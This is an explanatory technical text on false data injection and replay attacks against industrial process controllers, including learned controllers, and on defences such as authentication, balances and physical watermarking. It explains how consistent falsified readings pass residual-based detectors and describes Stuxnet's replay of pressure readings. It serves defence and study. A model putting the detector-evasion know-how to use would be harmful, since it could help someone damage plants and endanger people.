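Safety functions, such as an automatic trip that stops the feed to a tank, need sensors separate from those used for control. If the trip and the controller share a level gauge that reads too low, the controller overfills the tank and the trip doesn't act. Suppose the control sensor reads too low once in ten years, and a separate trip fails to act one time in a hundred. If the failures are independent, an overflow occurs about once in 1,000 years. With a shared sensor, it occurs once in ten years. If 5 per cent of the control sensor's faults also disable the separate trip sensor, an overflow occurs about once in 170 years, so the two sensors should also differ in type and maintenance. Limits inside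 a learned controller don't count as a separate safety function if they use the controller's own measurements.

The plant also has to test the safety sensor in a way that reveals its likely faults. Every six months, technicians at Texas City checked a critical high-level alarm on the drum that received the overflow, usually by pushing its float up with a metal rod. The alarm didn't sound when the drum filled, and the CSB later found that the float had a hole and was full of liquid. Raising the liquid level in the float chamber, as the manufacturer recommended, would have tested whether the float could still rise.

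## Deliberately falsified and replayed measurements

Most of the earlier redundancy calculations assumed that faults happen by chance. Those calculations do not apply to deliberate falsification, because someone with access to both signals can falsify them at the same moment and by matching amounts, keep every reading within its plausible range, and choose the time. An oxygen reading that is 0.5 mg/L too high does little harm on a quiet night, but during the morning peak it can let ammonium through to the river.

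In false data injection, someone makes the controller receive a number that differs from the one an untampered sensor would have supplied. *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks* (2023) uses this definition, which covers interference with the sensor itself and with the data on its way to the controller. Replay is a special case in which the false numbers are earlier readings from the same plant:

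measurement received now = reading from τ steps ago

Checking for values that stop changing can detect an accidentally frozen or stale reading, but not a replayed signal, which still varies with real process noise.

During a replay the loop is open, because the readings no longer depend on the controller's actions. A memoryless policy whose inputs are all replayed repeats its actions from the recorded period, so both the readings and the actions look normal. With a PID loop, the replay may be detectable if the recorded oxygen averages slightly below the setpoint, because the air valve then moves gradually to its limit, as it does with a frozen reading.

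### Why consistent false data can pass a check

Many detectors raise an alarm when the gap between a measurement and its predicted value is too large. A small gap shows that the readings agree with the model and with one another, but they can still be wrong. Suppose a pipe carries 100 cubic metres an hour and splits into two branches. If an attacker changes the readings to 80 for the pipe and 40 for each branch, the flows still balance, but the reported total is 20 cubic metres an hour too low.

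| Readings (m³/h) | Main pipe | Branch A | Branch B | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | 100 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| One wrong | 110 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
| All 10 per cent too high | 110 | 66 | 44 | 0 |

The last row could equally come from healthy meters on a pipe that really carries 110, and it's impossible to tell the two cases apart from these three numbers alone. If two of the meters can be fully trusted, their readings determine the third flow, so a false reading on the third meter can be detected. One trusted meter isn't enough, because the other two could be wrong by amounts that cancel.

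A model that predicts readings over time has the same weakness. In the oxygen balance from the first section, any history of oxygen and air flow is consistent with some rate of bacterial consumption. The detector therefore finds no discrepancy between predicted and measured values when false readings correspond to a believable load.

The cause of a detector's alarm may be unclear. *On the Feasibility of Distinguishing Between Process Disturbances and Intrusions* (2017) compared a natural loss of feed with a deliberate manipulation of the feed valve's signal in the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant. The measured feed flow was almost identical in the two runs. In both, the plant shut down after 17 hours and 43 minutes because the liquid level in one column was too low. The manipulation affected an actuator rather than a sensor, but operators who have only the plant's readings face the same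 difficulty with false measurements.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malicious software aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, carried out the best-known industrial replay of measurements. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, explains that the plant's centrifuges operate near vacuum and a rise in pressure can damage their rotors. A protection system measured the pressure in each group of centrifuges and opened an exhaust valve when the pressure exceeded a setpoint. One controller could handle the valves and pressure sensors for up to 984 centrifuges.

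An early version of Stuxnet cut the controller's legitimate program off from its real inputs and outputs. According to Langner, it recorded 21 seconds of sensor values and replayed them in a loop during the attack. The legitimate program kept running on these false inputs, and the operators' screens and software alarms showed normal operation. As with the stuck gauge at Buncefield, the alarms depended on the same readings as the display. The controller followed fixed rules, but a learned policy would have received the same false readings.

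The extent of the damage Stuxnet did is uncertain. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* reports a major problem that directly affected at least 11 cascades (groups of centrifuges) between November 2009 and late January 2010. But up to 10 per cent of the centrifuges at Natanz could break each year in normal operation, and Langner accepts that the problems recorded in 2009 could have had another cause. Stuxnet also contained a second, simpler routine that changed rotor speeds, so the breakdowns do not show what the pressure replay achieved.

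### Tests of learned controllers

The clearest figures on a learned controller come from *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026), a study of a simulated electricity network. Chung and Zhang trained policies to set inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries once an hour, keeping the voltage at each of 123 points within 5 per cent of its nominal value. The tests covered 50 simulated days and used two methods of falsifying the voltage readings, both of which assumed full knowledge of the policy. The false readings could differ from the true ones by up to 10 per cent of the nominal voltage.

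| Training | Voltage readings in the test | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | True | 650 |
| Ordinary | Falsified, simpler method | 3,000 |
| Ordinary | Falsified, stronger method | 5,437 |
| Against the simpler method | Falsified, simpler method | 0 |
| Against the simpler method | Falsified, stronger method | 257 |
| Against the stronger method | Falsified, either method | 0 |

The stronger method caused more violations than the simpler one, although only 44 per cent of its false readings differed from the true ones by the maximum amount, compared with 92 per cent for the simpler method. A detector that checks only for large errors could therefore miss the more harmful false readings.

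Worst-case training removed nearly all the violations, but the errors in the test readings were no larger than those in training. The ordinary policy was a weak baseline, with 650 violations even when every reading was true. Both specially trained policies also earned more reward than the ordinary policy on true readings, so some of the improvement may come from better training in general. Chung and Zhang did not test a PID controller or an MPC.

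*Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (Garcés, Rojas and colleagues, 2026) does compare learned and conventional control, on a much simpler simulated process with one input and one output. The learned policies adjusted the constants of a PID controller or the weights of an MPC during operation. The comparison controllers included adaptive control, ordinary PID and ordinary MPC. The false data took the form of a growing bias, extra noise or a frozen measurement.

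The learning-tuned PID and MPC had the lowest average error and the least variation. The MPC version deviated least during disturbances, while the PID version reacted more sharply around the attacks. Adaptive control and a controller based on a fitted linear model deviated more, especially under drift and frozen readings. The choice of reward also affected resilience, and the most resilient policies were rewarded for reducing a combination of present and accumulated error.

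These results are weaker evidence about deliberate falsification than they appear, because the three forms of false data are ordinary sensor faults, and nobody chose their size or timing to do the most harm. The policies received the measurement, the setpoint, the error and the previous action, but no second measurement that could reveal a bias. The paper also uses the same symbol for the measured output and the output in its error scores, so it is unclear whether a hidden bias counted as an error.

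One of the resilience scores has a further problem:

adaptive capacity = 1 − (squared error after recovery / squared error before the attack)

In the formula Garcés and colleagues use, a controller that returns exactly to its pre-attack error scores 0, and only one that ends up with a lower error scores higher. They nevertheless treat a score between 0 and 1 as partial recovery.

Conventional controllers can fail badly too. In *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), falsified readings drove the reactor pressure to an unsafe level after two hours in a simulated Tennessee Eastman plant run by an established conventional control scheme. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) redesigned a conventional controller for four connected, simulated water tanks. When one sensor was falsified, the redesign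 made the levels in two tanks more robust and the levels in the other two less robust. The processes and false data differ too much between these studies to show whether learned controllers are more vulnerable in general.

### Authenticated messages

The defences differ in what they test, and some also help with ordinary faults.

| Defence | False data | Replay | Frozen sensor | Slow drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
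| Authenticated messages | Yes, if the change occurs on the network | Yes, if messages carry a counter | No | No |
| Independent measurement | Yes, unless someone falsifies both | Yes, once the process differs from the recording | Yes, once the process moves | Yes, unless both drift together |
| Physical balance | Yes, unless the false readings agree | Only if the replayed readings conflict with live ones | Yes, once the flows change | Only if the drift is large enough |
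| Physical watermarking | Only if the echo is missing or wrong | Yes | Yes | No |

To authenticate a message, the sender attaches a code calculated from the message and a secret key. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the codes differ. A counter inside the message lets the receiver detect when someone resends an old message. The receiver can also use the counter to detect a dead link and the code to detect messages corrupted by a network fault.

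Many plants lack this protection. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* explains that older industrial protocols were designed for reliability and uptime, so anyone with network access can change a message undetected. Secure versions have existed for more than two decades, according to February 2026 CISA guidance quoted by MeriTalk, but barriers have kept plants from adopting them widely. In January 2025, CISA and partner agencies listed weak authentication, limited logging and insecure default passwords among the common weaknesses of industrial products.

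Authentication verifies the source of a reading, but not its accuracy. A fouled oxygen probe's inaccurate readings still carry valid authentication codes. Authentication between instrument and controller also would not have stopped Stuxnet, which changed the signals inside the controller.

*Encrypted model predictive control design for security to cyberattacks* encrypts the links between sensors, a model predictive controller and actuators in two chemical process examples, to hide the contents of their messages. The encryption works on whole numbers, so the system has to round its measurements and control actions. Greater accuracy requires more computing, and the controller has to tolerate the remaining errors.

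### Independent measurements and balances

An independent measurement helps only if the same person can't change both readings. Three oxygen probes connected to one data server protect against a single broken probe, but someone with access to the server can falsify all three readings and therefore their median. A local gauge that staff read by eye, or a laboratory sample, is harder to falsify through the plant network. These checks are slow, but they also detect drift and frozen sensors.

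Balances are inexpensive because they use existing instruments, and they catch many ordinary faults. Guarding against deliberate falsification also requires separate wiring or another form of protection for at least some of the meters. A balance that draws on two data systems is therefore more useful than one that takes every number from the same server.

*Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) simulated a cart with a wheel sensor, a camera and a motion sensor. A cumulative-sum detector checked for false data, using a threshold that kept false alarms below 5 per cent. The defence allowed for the detector missing 30 per cent of attacks. The cart, like the walking robots described earlier, has more overlapping measurements than a typical aeration tank.

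### Physical watermarking

Physical watermarking tests whether a sensor reading reflects the controller's current commands. The controller adds a small random signal, the watermark, to its actuator command and keeps a private record of it. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (2018) explains that a detector checks whether the plant responds as its model predicts. A replayed measurement contains the response to an old watermark instead of the current one.

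The heated vessel from the earlier examples shows how this works. Its temperature deviation changes according to

next deviation = 0.8 × deviation + 0.1 × (valve change + watermark) + noise

The detector predicts the next reading from the current one, including the effect of the watermark. With a healthy sensor, the gap between reading and prediction is just noise. During a replay, the memoryless policy repeats its old valve changes, so the gap becomes

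gap = 0.1 × (old watermark − present watermark) + noise

The detector multiplies each gap by the current watermark and averages the results. The average stays near zero when the sensor is healthy but becomes negative during a replay. Without a watermark, the gap would contain only noise in both cases, and the detector would miss the replay.

For a noise level of 0.2 °C, the next table shows how many steps the average takes to reach three times its normal scatter and how much the watermark disturbs the temperature. All variations are standard deviations.

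| Watermark (% of valve opening) | Steps to detect a replay | Added temperature variation (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 144 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 36 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.25 |

Doubling the watermark cuts the detection time to a quarter, but it also wears the valve faster and doubles the temperature variation, which quadruples a penalty based on squared error. At one step a minute, detection at the middle setting would take a little over half an hour.

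Designers try to improve detection without further reducing control performance. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) chooses the signal by trading one off against the other. *Co-Design of Watermarking and Robust Control for Security in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Goyal, Somarakis and colleagues, 2022) designs the controller and the watermark together and applies the method to a simplified three-tank chemical system. *A Nonlinear Incremental Approach for Replay Attack Detection* (2026) instead adds the signal to an existing nonlinear system without redesigning its controller. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) replaces the usual random signal with one derived from delayed feedback. In its temperature-control example, detection and control performance were at least comparable to those of the usual method.

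Most of this theory concerns linear processes with random noise and a squared-error cost. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) notes that in this setting the best controller is the same whatever the strength of the watermark, which makes the watermark's effect on performance easy to calculate. This isn't guaranteed for a neural-network policy, so an engineer would have to measure the effect in simulation and include the watermark in training, so that the policy doesn't respond to the resulting changes in the measurements as if they were a disturbance.

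Watermarking also detects a frozen sensor, a dead link or a swapped tag, because the expected echo is missing in each case. A sensor that has lost a fifth of its gain still returns four fifths of the echo, so in the vessel example a 1 per cent watermark would take about 900 steps to reveal the fault. Like the earlier air-flow check, watermarking misses a constant bias, whether it comes from a fault or someone adds it to the live signal.

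### Keeping the process running after an alarm

Detecting an attack doesn't determine what the controller should do next. *Optimal real-time control of water distribution systems undergoing cyber-physical attacks* identifies this gap in research on water systems. It connects a learning agent to a simulation of the pipe network and its control devices, so that the agent can look for the best actions during an attack.

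Other designs replace or correct the suspect reading. *Learning-based Framework for Sensor Fault-Tolerant Building HVAC Control with Model-assisted Learning* (2021) uses a neural network to predict a building's temperature from past data. The system then selects either this prediction or the sensor reading, which may be faulty or falsified, for the learned controller to act on. *Load frequency control based on reinforcement learning for microgrids* combines a learned controller for a small electricity grid with an observer that estimates the false data, the grid's true state, and changes in its load. Both methods can also be used for ordinary sensor faults, but they depend on a model or past data that nobody has corrupted.

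The simplest fallback, one of the methods compared in the cart simulation, is to ignore all the sensors and rely on predictions. As in an analyzer outage, the error can grow for as long as the controller runs without measurements. *Enhancing Cybersecurity of Chemical Process Control Systems* describes detection methods that, combined with an MPC, guarantee safety for some time after an attack. Operators could use that time to check a local gauge, take a sample or shut the process down.
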